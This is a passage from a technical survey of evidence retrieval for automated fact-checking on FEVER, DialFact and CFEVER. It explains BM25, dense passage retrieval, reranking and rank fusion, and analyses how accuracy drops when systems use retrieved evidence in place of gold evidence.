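A model's memory is also least useful for new claims, which are where fact-checkers most need help. A rumour that started yesterday is not in any model's training data, so a system depends far more on search to check it than to check a familiar claim from Wikipedia.

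## How evidence is found in Wikipedia by name, keyword and learned similarity

FEVER's evidence store has about 25 million sentences, and for most claims only one or two of them matter. The verdict model can process only a handful, so a search program must first discard nearly everything else, quickly. Systems find candidate pages or passages in three main ways. Entity search looks for Wikipedia pages whose titles match names in the claim. Keyword search ranks texts by the words they share with the claim. Dense retrieval turns the claim and every passage into vectors and looks for passages whose vectors are close to the claim's. Many systems then run a slower, more precise model over the candidates to choose sentences for the verdict model.

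### Searching by name

A Wikipedia article usually covers one entity, such as a person, place or film, and has that entity's name as its title. FEVER's annotators wrote claims about the subjects of pages, so a claim often contains the title of the page needed to check it. *UKP-Athene* (Hanselowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes how Athene, which came third in the 2018 contest, used this overlap.

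1. A parser works out the grammar of the claim, and the program treats every noun phrase as a possible name. It also tries the whole claim and all the words before the main verb, because some titles are not noun phrases. In "Down With Love is a 2003 comedy film," the noun phrases are "Love" and "a 2003 comedy film". Only the words before the verb give the film's title.
2. The program sends each possible name to the MediaWiki API, the interface that lets other software use Wikipedia's own search engine, and keeps the seven best-matching titles. It also looks for exact matches among the titles in FEVER's 2017 copy, since the live site has changed.
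3. It discards any page whose title contains a word that the claim lacks, ignoring word endings and anything in parentheses. For the claim above, a page called "Love Actually" would go.

This search succeeded for 93.55% of the development claims when the program kept seven titles per name, and for 92.60% when it kept three. These figures probably include NEI claims as successes, since those claims need no page. If so, the search found the necessary pages for about 90% of the supported and refuted claims.

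Its failures mostly come from names. One claim misspells the writer Homer Hickam as "Homer Hickman", so the third step removed the right page. The claim "Alex Jones is apolitical" needs the page "Alex Jones (radio host)", which Wikipedia's search did not return. Thorne and colleagues report that the winning team, UNC-NLP, ranked candidate pages partly by page views. This may help when several pages share a name.

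Entity search cannot find a page that the claim does not name. This is a minor problem in FEVER but a serious one in HoVer, whose claims often replace a name with a description.

### Searching by keyword

Keyword search does not require names. The classic formula, TF-IDF, scores a text by the words it shares with the claim. Each shared word adds the number of times it occurs in the text (term frequency) multiplied by a weight that is larger for words found in few texts (inverse document frequency). Sharing the word "Politkovskaya" therefore raises the score much more than sharing the word "story".

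TF-IDF in its simplest form has two faults. A text that repeats a word twenty times gets twenty times the credit, and long texts have an advantage because they contain more words. BM25 corrects both:

$$\text{BM25}(c,d)=\sum_{t\in c}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)},\qquad \text{IDF}(t)=\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in text $d$, $|d|$ is the length of the text, and $\text{avg}$ is the average text length. $N$ is the number of texts in the collection, and $n_t$ is the number that contain $t$. The setting $k_1$ limits how much repetition adds to the score, and $b$ controls the correction for length. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, found that $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$ worked well on Wikipedia. With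 those values, in a text of average length, a word that occurs once contributes its IDF weight, a word that occurs twice contributes 1.31 times its weight, and further repetition never raises the contribution above 1.9 times.

The claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" is an example of how the formula can go wrong. The table shows scores for the gold sentence, which refutes the claim, and for an invented sentence that doesn't identify the largest island. The scores are based on a hypothetical collection of a million texts averaging 20 words, made-up word counts, and a program that ignores common words such as "is".

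| Claim word | Texts with the word | IDF | "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island." | "Taveuni is the third-largest island in Fiji." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | 1,000 | 6.91 | 0 | 7.79 |
| largest | 20,000 | 3.91 | 0 | 4.41 |
| island | 30,000 | 3.51 | 4.04 | 3.96 |
| Kauai | 200 | 8.51 | 9.82 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **13.86** | **16.16** |

The useless sentence ranks higher because it shares three words with the claim and the gold sentence shares two. The word that refutes the claim, "Hawaiian", adds nothing to the gold sentence's BM25 score because it does not appear in the claim. False claims generally pose this difficulty because a supporting sentence tends to repeat the claim's words, but a refuting sentence replaces the important one with another.

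The false word can also lead the search to the wrong page. In "Furia is adapted from a short story by Anna Politkovskaya," the false part is a rare surname, which BM25 weights heavily, so pages about the journalist may rank above the page about the film.

Page titles can help retrieval. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a collection of search benchmarks that includes FEVER, stored each page's title and text as separate fields so that BM25 could match either. Velev (2026) compared 33 retrievers in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, but put everything in one field and warned that this gives different results. The "BM25" results reported in two papers may therefore come from different searches.

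### Searching by learned similarity

BM25 cannot match different words that have the same meaning. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the relevant passage says "villain". Their alternative, dense passage retrieval (DPR), learns to place texts with related meanings close together.

1. The program cuts Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and puts the page title before each one. A BERT network, the passage encoder, turns every passage into a vector of 768 numbers.
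2. When a question or claim $q$ arrives, another BERT network, the query encoder, turns it into a vector of the same length.
3. The score of a passage $p$ is the inner product of the two vectors. The program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{768}E_Q(q)_i\,E_P(p)_i$$

4. An index returns the passages with the highest scores.

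Because neither network reads the query and the passage together, the program can compute all the passage vectors in advance. For DPR, this preparation took about 17 hours, compared with half an hour for a keyword index. DPR could then process 995 questions a second on one server.

The training data consists of questions, each paired with a passage $p^+$ that answers it. For each question the program also needs some wrong passages $p_1^-,\dots,p_n^-$, and it minimises

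$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

This is the same cross-entropy loss that trains a verdict model, with passages in place of labels.

The wrong passages come mostly from the same batch, the group of examples that the program processes in one training step. In a batch of 128 questions, the right passage for each question serves as a wrong passage for the other 127. The program has already computed all the vectors, so these comparisons take almost no additional computation.

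Suppose a batch includes the claim "Al Jardine is an American rhythm guitarist", and its correct passage scores 5. Passages about Lily James and the film *Furia*, which belong to other claims in the batch, score 2 and 1. The correct passage gets a probability of $e^5/(e^5+e^2+e^1)=0.94$, and the loss is 0.07. The encoders learn little from this example because a passage about a guitarist is easy to tell from one about an actress or a film.

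Adding a passage about the Beach Boys that doesn't mention Jardine's instrument, with a score of 4.5, lowers the probability of the right passage to 0.60 and raises the loss to 0.52, so training now pushes the encoders to distinguish the two Beach Boys passages. Wrong passages this close to the right one are called hard negatives. Karpukhin and colleagues chose theirs from passages that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. Trained with 127 wrong passages from the batch, DPR had an answer among its top five passages for 55.8% of the development questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Adding one hard negative per question raised this to 65.8%.

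### The right topic but the wrong sentence

According to *Learning Diverse Document Representations with Deep Query Interactions for Dense Retrieval* (2022), training on wrong passages from the same batch helps a retriever distinguish topics, while training on hard negatives helps it make finer distinctions within a topic. DPR is trained on far more same-batch passages than hard negatives, so it may learn topics better than details.

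DPR probably also misses evidence for claims because it was trained on questions. A question such as "What instrument does Al Jardine play?" leaves out the answer, and DPR learns to find passages that supply it. A claim already contains an answer, which may be false, and the query encoder mixes that answer into the vector. For the *Furia* claim, the vector represents a film based on a story by Politkovskaya, and no passage about such a film exists.

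A single vector can also hold only limited information. A 100-word passage may mention a person's birthplace, career and awards, and one decisive date can have little influence on the 768 numbers in the passage's vector. Velev notes that this limit is also mathematical, because with vectors of a fixed size, no query can rank certain combinations of passages together at the top.

On *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of claims made in conversation, DPR usually returned documents on the right topic but often missed the evidence sentence. Even after fine-tuning on conversations, it found a document with gold evidence for 58.8% of claims, compared with 75.0% for entity search.

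They report verdict accuracy under the headings "Oracle-Evidence", "Wiki-Evidence" and "DPR-Evidence". Both retrieved conditions use Wikipedia, although the headings might suggest that DPR is a separate source. "Wiki-Evidence" comes from entity search through the MediaWiki API, and "DPR-Evidence" comes from dense retrieval. In both, the same kind of model then chooses the sentences. Similar labels in other papers usually have the same meaning, because DPR's standard collection of passages is a copy of Wikipedia. A difference between two such columns reflects how well each method searches, not how good or complete the source is.

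### Choosing the sentences

A page search gives the system dozens or hundreds of sentences, and it can return at most five of them for the FEVER score. Teams in the 2018 contest chose these sentences by counting shared keywords, comparing sentence vectors or training a classifier on the gold evidence.

Hanselowski and colleagues trained a network that reads the claim and a sentence together and gives the pair a relevance score. Let $s_p$ be the score with gold evidence and $s_n$ the score with other sentences. The loss for each comparison is

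$$\max(0,\;1+s_n-s_p),$$

which is zero once the gold evidence leads by at least one point. If the gold evidence scores 2.0 and the other sentences score 1.5, the loss is 0.5 and training widens the gap. The other sentences come from the same pages as the gold evidence, so the network has to learn which sentence on the right page matters. Averaging ten such networks and keeping the top five sentences gave a recall of 87.10% on the development set, nearly twice the baseline's 44.22%.

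Returning the top five sentences instead of only the top one raised the system's label accuracy from 60.03% to 68.49% and its FEVER score from 54.80% to 64.74%.

Some gold sentences look irrelevant when read alone. The only gold evidence supporting the claim "Daggering is nontraditional" is the sentence "This dance is not a traditional dance," which doesn't name daggering. Neither the claim nor the sentence indicates to the network that daggering is a dance. For the claim that Henry II of France has three cars, the evidence combines a sentence giving the king's death in 1559 with one dating the modern car to 1886. The network ranked the sentence about cars very low because only the claim connects it to Henry.

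### Reranking

A *reranker* applies the same idea to whole passages. It is usually a cross-encoder, a network that processes the claim and one passage as a single text and produces a relevance score. Every word of the claim can influence how the network interprets every word of the passage, which makes a cross-encoder more sensitive to details than DPR. However, it cannot process any passages before the claim arrives.

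Systems therefore use a fast search to find perhaps 100 candidates and rerank only those. In tests by Thakur and colleagues on a million texts, BM25 took about 20 milliseconds per query, and BM25 with a small reranker took 450 milliseconds even with a graphics processor. At that rate, reranking all 5.4 million pages in BEIR's copy of FEVER's Wikipedia would take nearly seven hours per claim.

A reranker cannot recover pages that the fast search missed. On FEVER, BM25's top 100 results included 93.1% of the relevant pages and DPR's included 84.0%, so even a perfect reranker would still miss some of them with either search.

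*Late interaction*, the method behind a retriever called ColBERT, is a compromise between DPR and a cross-encoder. It stores a vector $u'_j$ for every token of a text instead of one for the whole text. At search time it matches each claim token $u_i$ with the most similar token in the text and adds up the similarities:

$$s(c,d)=\sum_i\max_j u_i^{\top}u'_j$$

ColBERT can match a rare name in the claim to the same name in the text, much as keyword search does, and can still match "bad guy" to "villain". However, it needs more storage than DPR. For a million texts, ColBERT's index took 20 gigabytes and DPR's took 3.

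### Combining keyword and dense rankings

Keyword and dense search make different mistakes, so many systems run both. Karpukhin and colleagues took the top 2,000 passages from each and ranked them by the sum

$$\text{BM25}(q,p)+\lambda\,\text{sim}(q,p),$$

with $\lambda=1.1$. The sum did not always help. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, it put an answer in the top 20 for 71.5% of questions, compared with 68.8% for BM25 and 63.2% for DPR. On Natural Questions, DPR alone managed 78.4%, and adding the much weaker BM25 lowered this to 76.6%.

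A weighted sum has the drawback that the two scores are on different scales, so someone has to choose $\lambda$. *Reciprocal rank fusion* avoids this by using only the positions in the two lists. In the version used by Pavlíček and colleagues, the fused score of a passage $d$ is

$$\sum_{L}\frac{1}{60+r_L(d)},$$

where $r_L(d)$ is the number of passages above $d$ in list $L$. A passage that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other gets $1/60=0.017$. A passage that ranks tenth in both gets $2/69=0.029$ and finishes higher. Fusion therefore favours passages that both searches consider relevant, even if neither puts them at the top. This can hurt evidence that only one search is able to find, such as a refuting sentence with few words in common with the claim.

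Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, combined keyword search and dense retrieval for a harder task, finding the sources of Wikipedia citations among 134 million web pages. Keyword search found more of the cited pages than dense retrieval did, and taking 100 passages from each found more than either did alone. After reranking, the cited page came first nearly half the time.

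### FEVER results in KILT and BEIR

Two older benchmarks compare these methods on FEVER. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) links 11 datasets to a single copy of Wikipedia. It scores retrieval by *R-precision*, the share of the needed pages found among the top $R$ results, where $R$ is the number of pages needed. For a claim that needs one page, only the first result counts.

BEIR uses *nDCG@10*, which gives partial credit for lower positions. Each relevant page at position $i$ in the top ten earns $1/\log_2(i+1)$, and the score is the sum of these values divided by the highest possible sum. If a claim has one relevant page, the score is 1 when that page comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.5 when it comes third and 0 when it is outside the top ten. The table gives both measures as percentages.

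| Benchmark | Search method | Trained on FEVER? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KILT (R-precision) | TF-IDF | no | 50.9 |
| | DPR trained on questions | no | 55.3 |
| | Entity linking | no | 63.7 |
| | DPR with a BERT reranker | reranker only | 72.9 |
| | DPR trained on all KILT tasks | yes | 74.5 |
| BEIR (nDCG@10) | DPR trained on questions | no | 56.2 |
| | BM25 | no | 75.3 |
| | ColBERT | no | 77.1 |
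| | BM25 with a reranker | no | 81.9 |

DPR beats keyword search in KILT and loses badly to it in BEIR, but the two benchmarks use different keyword searches. KILT uses TF-IDF on full articles, whereas BEIR uses BM25 with a separate title field on texts that average 85 words. The benchmarks' scores also measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly.

Both benchmarks show that DPR does poorly on FEVER when trained only on questions. The KILT scores suggest that much of this is due to the training data rather than the model's design, because DPR gained 19 points when its training included FEVER and the other tasks. *CorpusLM* (2024) reports scores for finding the right passage instead of the right page, which is closer to what a verdict model needs. BM25 scored 30.3% and DPR 59.1%, but this DPR was probably trained on FEVER too, since it did well on other KILT tasks that question-trained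 DPR fails.

BM25's high BEIR score may be partly due to how annotators wrote the claims. Karpukhin and colleagues think that BM25 beat DPR on SQuAD partly because annotators wrote the questions while looking at the passage and reused its words. FEVER's annotators also wrote claims while looking at source sentences. People usually make false statements online without first reading the Wikipedia page that refutes them, so keyword search may work less well on those statements.

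Incomplete annotation can also distort the comparison. In a collection of COVID-19 research, the original annotators had mostly seen texts that keyword searches return. When Thakur and colleagues judged the results that had been left unjudged, the dense retriever ANCE's score rose from 65.4% to 73.5%, while BM25's rose only from 65.6% to 66.8%. They did not repeat this for FEVER, but its annotations have gaps too. After the 2018 contest, volunteers checked evidence that systems had returned for 618 claims, chosen mainly from those that systems often got wrong, and found 308 valid sets of evidence that the annotators had missed.

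### Retrievers of 2025 and 2026

Newer retrievers score much higher on FEVER. *UIBK-Embedding* (Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt, 2026) compares small models of up to 250 million parameters. The table shows the paper's own model and three recent late-interaction models.

| Retriever | Year | Trained on FEVER? | FEVER nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-ModernColBERT-v1 | 2025 | not stated | 87.7 |
| ColBERT-Zero | 2026 | not stated | 90.5 |
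| LateOn | 2026 | probably | 92.0 |
| UIBK-Embedding-v1 | 2026 | yes | 93.3 |

Single-vector models in the same comparison, some of them older, score between 87.4 and 94.8, so using one vector per text did not make DPR's low score in 2021 inevitable.

UIBK-Embedding also simplifies fusion. One network produces a vector for each token and a vector for the whole text, and stores the whole-text vector as three extra entries in the list of token vectors. The usual late-interaction formula then returns the token-matching score plus 0.75 times the whole-text similarity, so one index replaces two. The design rests on a finding that whole-text vectors are better when a long query has to match as a whole, while token vectors are better when the match depends on a single name or phrase.

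Training on FEVER makes these scores hard to interpret. UIBK-Embedding's training collection, which came from the makers of LateOn, includes FEVER. The practice is common, and *Influence Guided Sampling for Domain Adaptation of Text Retrievers* (2026) lists 109,810 FEVER examples in BEIR's training data. A retriever trained on them has learned how FEVER claims relate to Wikipedia pages, but BM25 and the 2021 models in BEIR had no such training. Some newer retrievers also learn from whether the verdict model succeeds with the passages they return.

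Retrievers that nearly always put the right page near the top for FEVER do much worse on the real-world claims of ClimateFEVER, although the set of Wikipedia pages to search is almost the same. UIBK-Embedding scored 44.9 and LateOn 39.7, both well above BM25's 21.3 from 2021. ClimateFEVER's claims are more than twice as long as FEVER's and have three relevant pages on average instead of 1.2, which makes the search harder.

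Pavlíček and colleagues avoided the training problem by choosing a dense encoder that had not been fine-tuned on FEVER. They searched 20.8 million two-sentence Wikipedia passages, reranked the candidates and passed at most eight to the verdict model. Of 66 FEVER claims that needed evidence, BM25 supplied a complete gold evidence set for 43 and dense retrieval for 54. Fusing the two rankings also gave 54, leaving the verdict model without a complete set for 12 claims (18%).

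## How much accuracy falls when gold evidence is replaced by retrieved evidence

On benchmarks built from Wikipedia, label accuracy falls by 3 to 38 points when retrieved evidence replaces gold evidence. Differences in search quality explain part of that range. Much of the rest comes from how researchers ran the comparison, especially what evidence they gave the model for claims labeled "not enough information" (NEI).

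### FEVER's 2018 baseline

Thorne and colleagues measured this drop in accuracy when they released FEVER. Their baseline system used TF-IDF to find the five Wikipedia pages closest to a claim, and then the five closest sentences on those pages. It joined the sentences into one text and passed it to one of two verdict models. The simpler model, a small neural network from a 2017 contest on fake news, used only word counts and a measure of word overlap. The better one, decomposable attention, matched each word of the claim with related words in the evidence, compared the matches and added up the comparisons to choose a label.

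To test the verdict models alone, they supplied gold sentences instead of retrieved ones. For NEI claims they used a sentence from the nearest page or a random one, as described earlier. The table shows label accuracy on the development set, with the FEVER score of the full system in the last column.

| Verdict model | Source of NEI sentences | Gold evidence | Retrieved evidence | Loss (points) | FEVER score |
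|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | nearest page | 80.82% | 52.09% | 28.73 | 32.57% |
| Decomposable attention | random | 88.00% | 50.37% | 37.63 | 23.53% |
| Word-count network | nearest page | 65.13% | 41.86% | 23.27 | 19.04% |
| Word-count network | random | 73.81% | 40.63% | 33.18 | 19.42% |

On the test set, the best of these systems had a label accuracy of 50.91%.

Pairing "not enough info" (NEI) claims with random sentences made both models score higher with gold evidence but lowered their label accuracy in the full system. For the NEI claim "Shakira is Canadian", a random training sentence might describe a river in Norway, while the sentences for supported and refuted claims are nearly always about the claim's subject. A model can therefore learn to answer NEI whenever the evidence is about something else, without learning to judge whether a sentence on the right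 subject settles the claim. This rule works in the gold test as long as the NEI claims there are also paired with random sentences.

A model trained with random sentences as evidence for "not enough info" (NEI) claims fails in the full system because the search picks sentences for their similarity to the claim. For "Shakira is Canadian", the search would probably return the sentence about a Colombian singer, and the model would label the claim supported or refuted because the sentence is on the right subject. Thorne and colleagues found that the model made this error on many NEI claims. Training with sentences from the nearest page prepares the model better for such retrieved evidence.

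Easy NEI claims probably also explain most of the higher gold score. In a related test, the models trained on random sentences recognised nearly every NEI claim. If decomposable attention did so here, its overall accuracy of 88.00% would imply about 82% on supported and refuted claims.

The researchers also gave the models whole gold pages instead of gold sentences. Decomposable attention's accuracy fell from 80.82% to 63.68% with nearest-page training and from 88.00% to 69.05% with random training. The pages still contained the needed sentences, so the extra text alone caused these drops of 17 to 19 points. In the full system, passing on all five retrieved pages without selecting sentences lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Some of the loss from gold to retrieved evidence can therefore come from added text rather than missing evidence. Long irrelevant text also worsened the performance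 of some of the newer models that Bernardelle and colleagues tested.

### The ceiling that search sets

Even a perfect verdict model loses points on the FEVER score when the search misses evidence. Suppose the three labels are equally common and the search returns a complete set of evidence for a share $r$ of the supported and refuted claims. The perfect model earns a point for every NEI claim, which is a third of the total, and for a share $r$ of the remaining two thirds:

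$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\,r$$

FEVER's baseline search found complete evidence for $r = 44.22\%$ of the claims that need it, which gives a ceiling of $0.3333 + 0.6667 \times 0.4422 = 62.81\%$, matching the figure Thorne and colleagues report. Before sentence selection, the five retrieved pages held complete evidence for 55.30% of these claims, which gives a ceiling of 70.20%. Selecting only five sentences from those pages therefore lowered the ceiling by about another 7 points.

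Retrieving more pages raises the ceiling. With 100 pages, $r$ is 86.59% and the ceiling is 91.06%. The published figures for 50 pages, an $r$ of 82.49% and a ceiling of 90.13%, do not fit the formula. That $r$ gives a ceiling of 88.33%, so one of the two published numbers is probably a misprint.

The formula depends on the mix of labels. On a test set without NEI claims, the ceiling is $r$. The ceiling applies only to the FEVER score. Label accuracy can exceed it, since a model can reach the right verdict from incomplete evidence, from memory or from the wording of the claim.

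The baseline's FEVER score was 32.57%, about half the maximum possible with the evidence it retrieved, so its verdict model made many mistakes that better retrieval would not have prevented.

### DialFact's three evidence conditions

DialFact, a dataset of conversational claims by Gupta and colleagues, allows a comparison of gold evidence with evidence from two kinds of search. Each of its 22,245 claims is the latest reply in a conversation from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of chats in which one speaker could consult Wikipedia. People wrote some of the replies and programs generated others, and annotators labelled them against Wikipedia evidence.

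In one conversation, someone asks where Elvis is from, and the reply is that "he" was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and moved to Memphis at 13. A search based only on the reply would not include Elvis's name. *BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) found at least one pronoun in 44.3% of the test claims.

DialFact's test set has 11,809 claims, split almost evenly among the three labels. Of the 3,935 "not enough information" (NEI) claims, 1,389 are "personal" statements that nobody could check against Wikipedia. Unlike FEVER, DialFact lists evidence for NEI claims too. For some of them, Gupta and colleagues added the Wikipedia passage behind the original reply in the conversation. The gold evidence for an NEI claim is therefore usually on the right subject but does not show whether the claim is true.

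They compared six verdict models:

- DNLI and DECODE come from research on whether replies in a conversation contradict one another.
- VitaminC learned from the contrastive Wikipedia revisions described earlier.
- Colloquial and CorefBERT-Colloquial learned from FEVER claims rewritten in conversational language.
- Aug-WoW also learned from artificial claims that the researchers made from Wizard of Wikipedia.

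Each model received gold evidence, evidence from entity search and evidence from DPR in turn. Aug-WoW did best, with these results:

| Evidence | Document recall | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | – | 69.2% |
| Entity search | 75.0% | 51.6% |
| DPR | 58.8% | 51.5% |

Guessing would score about 33%, so Aug-WoW's advantage over guessing was 36 points with gold evidence and 18 with either search.

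### Why entity search and DPR tied

Entity search found the right document for 16 points more of the claims, but gained almost nothing in accuracy. Let $d$ be the share of claims for which a search finds the right document, $a$ the accuracy on those claims and $b$ the accuracy on the others, so that

$$A = d\,a + (1-d)\,b.$$

If $a$ and $b$ were the same for both searches, the two accuracies would differ by $0.162\,(a-b)$. A difference of 0.1 points would then mean that $a$ and $b$ are less than one point apart, so finding the right document would hardly affect accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the 18 points that gold evidence adds.

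More likely, the documents that entity search found were less useful to the verdict model. If Aug-WoW was right a third of the time when the document was missing, its accuracy when the document was present would be 57.7% with entity search and 64.2% with DPR.

One reason could be that the verdict model reads selected sentences. DPR searches for short passages instead of whole pages, so a successful search may already have narrowed the choice of sentences. DPR's recall may also understate its value, because a different Wikipedia page can contain the same fact without counting as a match. "Not enough information" (NEI) claims narrow the difference further, because a bad search does little harm when the correct verdict is that the evidence is insufficient.

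Sentence recall should help decide between these explanations, but the published figures are hard to use. They are higher than the document recall, so the two measures must cover different sets of claims, because a search cannot return a sentence from a document it has not found. Gupta and colleagues do not state the denominator for sentence recall. It may include only claims whose document the search had already found. The product of the two recalls would give the share of all claims with the right sentence only in that case. For example, a hypothetical document recall of 75% and sentence recall of 80% would give 60%.

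Even document recall depends on which claims are included. *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue* (Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos, 2023) reports that a search using both the reply and the conversation had a recall of 76.5% with "not enough information" (NEI) claims included and 79.3% without them.

### When a larger model does worse

Gupta and colleagues also tried a verdict model built on BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT. It was more accurate than the smaller model with gold evidence but less accurate with retrieved evidence. Someone who chose between the two using gold evidence would have picked the worse model for actual use.

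The training data may be partly responsible. It paired NEI claims with random, unrelated evidence, as the weaker of the two FEVER methods did. A larger network can learn the patterns in such data more thoroughly, including the misleading one that evidence on the claim's subject always supports or refutes it.

A tendency to answer too readily could also come from the model itself. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a finding by Joren and colleagues that large language models answer when the evidence is insufficient instead of abstaining. Small models abstain or make mistakes even when the evidence is sufficient. The models in that study are far larger than BERT-large, so the comparison is loose.

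### Later results on DialFact

Chamoun and colleagues searched for the reply and each earlier line of the conversation separately, which raised document recall to 81.9%. They also took a document's relevance into account when choosing sentences from it. With this evidence, Aug-WoW's accuracy rose from 51.60% to 54.38%. Eight other comparisons, with different verdict models, showed gains of 0.4 to 1.8 points.

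Changing the verdict model's training made a larger difference. A model trained on FEVER alone scored 50.75% on DialFact. Adding VitaminC and DialFact's own data to the training raised this to 61.99% without the new search and 63.63% with it. The latter is only 6 points below Aug-WoW's score with gold evidence, but this model was trained on DialFact claims and would probably also score higher than Aug-WoW if given gold evidence.

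Park and Zubiaga found a much larger loss with a newer verdict model that had not been trained on DialFact. Its accuracy was 62.67% with gold evidence and 34.85% with retrieved evidence, barely better than guessing. They passed on only the single best passage of about 100 tokens. The F1 scores for each label reveal what happened:

| Label | F1 with gold evidence | F1 with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
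| Supported | 45.08% | 2.45% |
| Refuted | 76.77% | 15.99% |
| NEI | 61.42% | 49.37% |

A program that always answered NEI would have an F1 of 50% for that label and 0% for the others, so the model must have answered NEI most of the time. Missing evidence cannot explain all of this, since recall of the gold evidence was 53.5% on the claims that can be checked. The model evidently failed to use much of the evidence the search found. FEVER's baseline trained on random sentences, by contrast, chose supported or refuted too often.

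### LOREN on FEVER and two systems on CFEVER

LOREN, the model that judges a claim phrase by phrase, loses the least accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested it on FEVER's development set without the NEI claims. Its label accuracy fell by 2.8 points, from 88.92% with gold evidence to 86.12% with retrieved evidence, and its FEVER score fell by about 6 points, from 88.62% to 82.66%.

Evidence retrieval had improved greatly since 2018. LOREN used KGAT's retrieval method, which has a recall of 94.37% on the development set, compared with 44.22% for the baseline. But KGAT's recall is 87.47% on the test set, so accuracy would probably fall more there.

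Leaving out the NEI claims also makes the result look better. With all three labels included, LOREN's accuracy with retrieved evidence was 81.14%. If the same version of the model produced both figures, it classified only about 71% of NEI claims correctly. These are the claims for which related but inadequate sentences are most likely to mislead a model.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) followed FEVER's method to build *CFEVER*, a dataset of 30,012 claims from Chinese Wikipedia. They tested BEVERS, a leading FEVER system from 2023, and a simple system made from BM25 and BERT. The test set has 1,000 claims for each label.

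| System | Complete evidence found | Accuracy, gold | Accuracy, retrieved | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and BERT | 76.65% | 85.10% | 61.17% | 23.93 |
| BEVERS | 86.60% | 88.50% | 69.73% | 18.77 |

BEVERS reached 90.33% with gold evidence using a larger verdict model. Subtracting 69.73% from that figure would overstate the loss from using retrieved evidence, because the 69.73% comes from the smaller model.

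BEVERS lost 16 points more on CFEVER than LOREN did on FEVER, although its search recall was only 8 points lower. Differences in the datasets and the verdict models must explain part of this, and the NEI claims may too. The CFEVER comparison includes these claims, but they have no annotated evidence. If the model received no text or unrelated text for them in the gold test, they would have been easy to recognise, which would have raised gold accuracy and made the drop larger.

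### Accuracy with and without the needed evidence

Splitting a system's accuracy by what the search found gives a better idea of where the loss comes from. For supported and refuted claims, let $a_f$ be the accuracy when the search found complete evidence and $a_m$ the accuracy when it did not. Let $a_N$ be the accuracy on NEI claims. With the three labels in equal numbers,

$$A = \frac{2}{3}\big[r\,a_f + (1-r)\,a_m\big] + \frac{1}{3}\,a_N.$$

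Here is an invented example with 300 claims, 100 for each label. The search finds complete evidence for 150 of the 200 claims that need it, so $r$ is 75%.

| Claims | Number | Right with gold evidence | Right with retrieved evidence | Verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported or refuted, evidence found | 150 | 135 | 120 | 15 |
| Supported or refuted, evidence missing | 50 | 45 | 20 | 25 |
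| NEI | 100 | 85 | 60 | 25 |
| **Total** | **300** | **265** | **200** | **65** |

Accuracy falls from 88.3% to 66.7% when retrieved evidence replaces gold evidence, a loss of 65 correct verdicts. Missing evidence accounts for only 25 of these. Perfect recall alone would not recover the other 40, of which 15 involve claims whose evidence was retrieved along with less useful sentences, and 25 involve NEI claims that no longer had easy substitutes for gold evidence.

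Published results are enough to calculate part of this split. Label accuracy minus the FEVER score is the share of all claims that a system labelled correctly without complete evidence. Dividing this by $\frac{2}{3}(1-r)$, the share of all claims whose evidence the search missed, gives $a_m$, the accuracy on those claims. Dividing the FEVER score by the ceiling gives the accuracy on all other claims, which are the NEI claims and those with complete evidence. The next table applies these calculations to the systems above. LOREN's test had no NEI claims, so its figures use $1-r$ in place of $\frac{2}{3}(1-r)$ and $r$ in place of the ceiling.

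| System | Accuracy where evidence was missing | Accuracy on remaining claims | Accuracy with gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER baseline, nearest page | 52% | 52% | 81% |
| FEVER baseline, random sentences | 72% | 37% | 88% |
| CFEVER, BM25 and BERT | 56% | 62% | 85% |
| CFEVER, BEVERS | 55% | 71% | 89% |
| LOREN, no NEI claims | 61% | 88% | 89% |

These are estimates, and they assume that each team counted complete evidence in the same way for its recall as for its FEVER score.

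All five systems were right more than half the time when the search had missed the annotated evidence. A model that never answered NEI could get about 50% right by guessing between supported and refuted. Wording that hints at the verdict, partial evidence and valid evidence that the annotators overlooked can all raise that figure. The FEVER baseline trained on random sentences reached 72% because it so often answered supported or refuted, but this lowered its accuracy on the remaining claims to only 37%.

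LOREN was almost as accurate on claims with complete retrieved evidence as on claims with gold evidence, so the irrelevant sentences retrieved alongside the evidence did little harm. The nearest-page FEVER baseline was much less accurate on the remaining claims than with gold evidence. If its accuracy with gold evidence was the same for every label, missing evidence explains only about 10 of the 29 percentage points it lost.

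### Why the losses are not directly comparable

Aug-WoW lost 18 points on DialFact and the FEVER baseline lost 29, but the gold conditions differ too much for this to show that evidence is easier to retrieve for dialogue than for encyclopedic claims. When the gold condition is harder, accuracy starts lower, so the loss can be smaller even if the search is no better. DialFact supplies real, related evidence for NEI claims, so a model has to detect that the evidence is inadequate. FEVER's gold score depends on which sentences are substituted as evidence for those claims. With the same search and the same type of network, the loss on FEVER was 29 points when the substitutes came from the nearest page and 38 when they were random.

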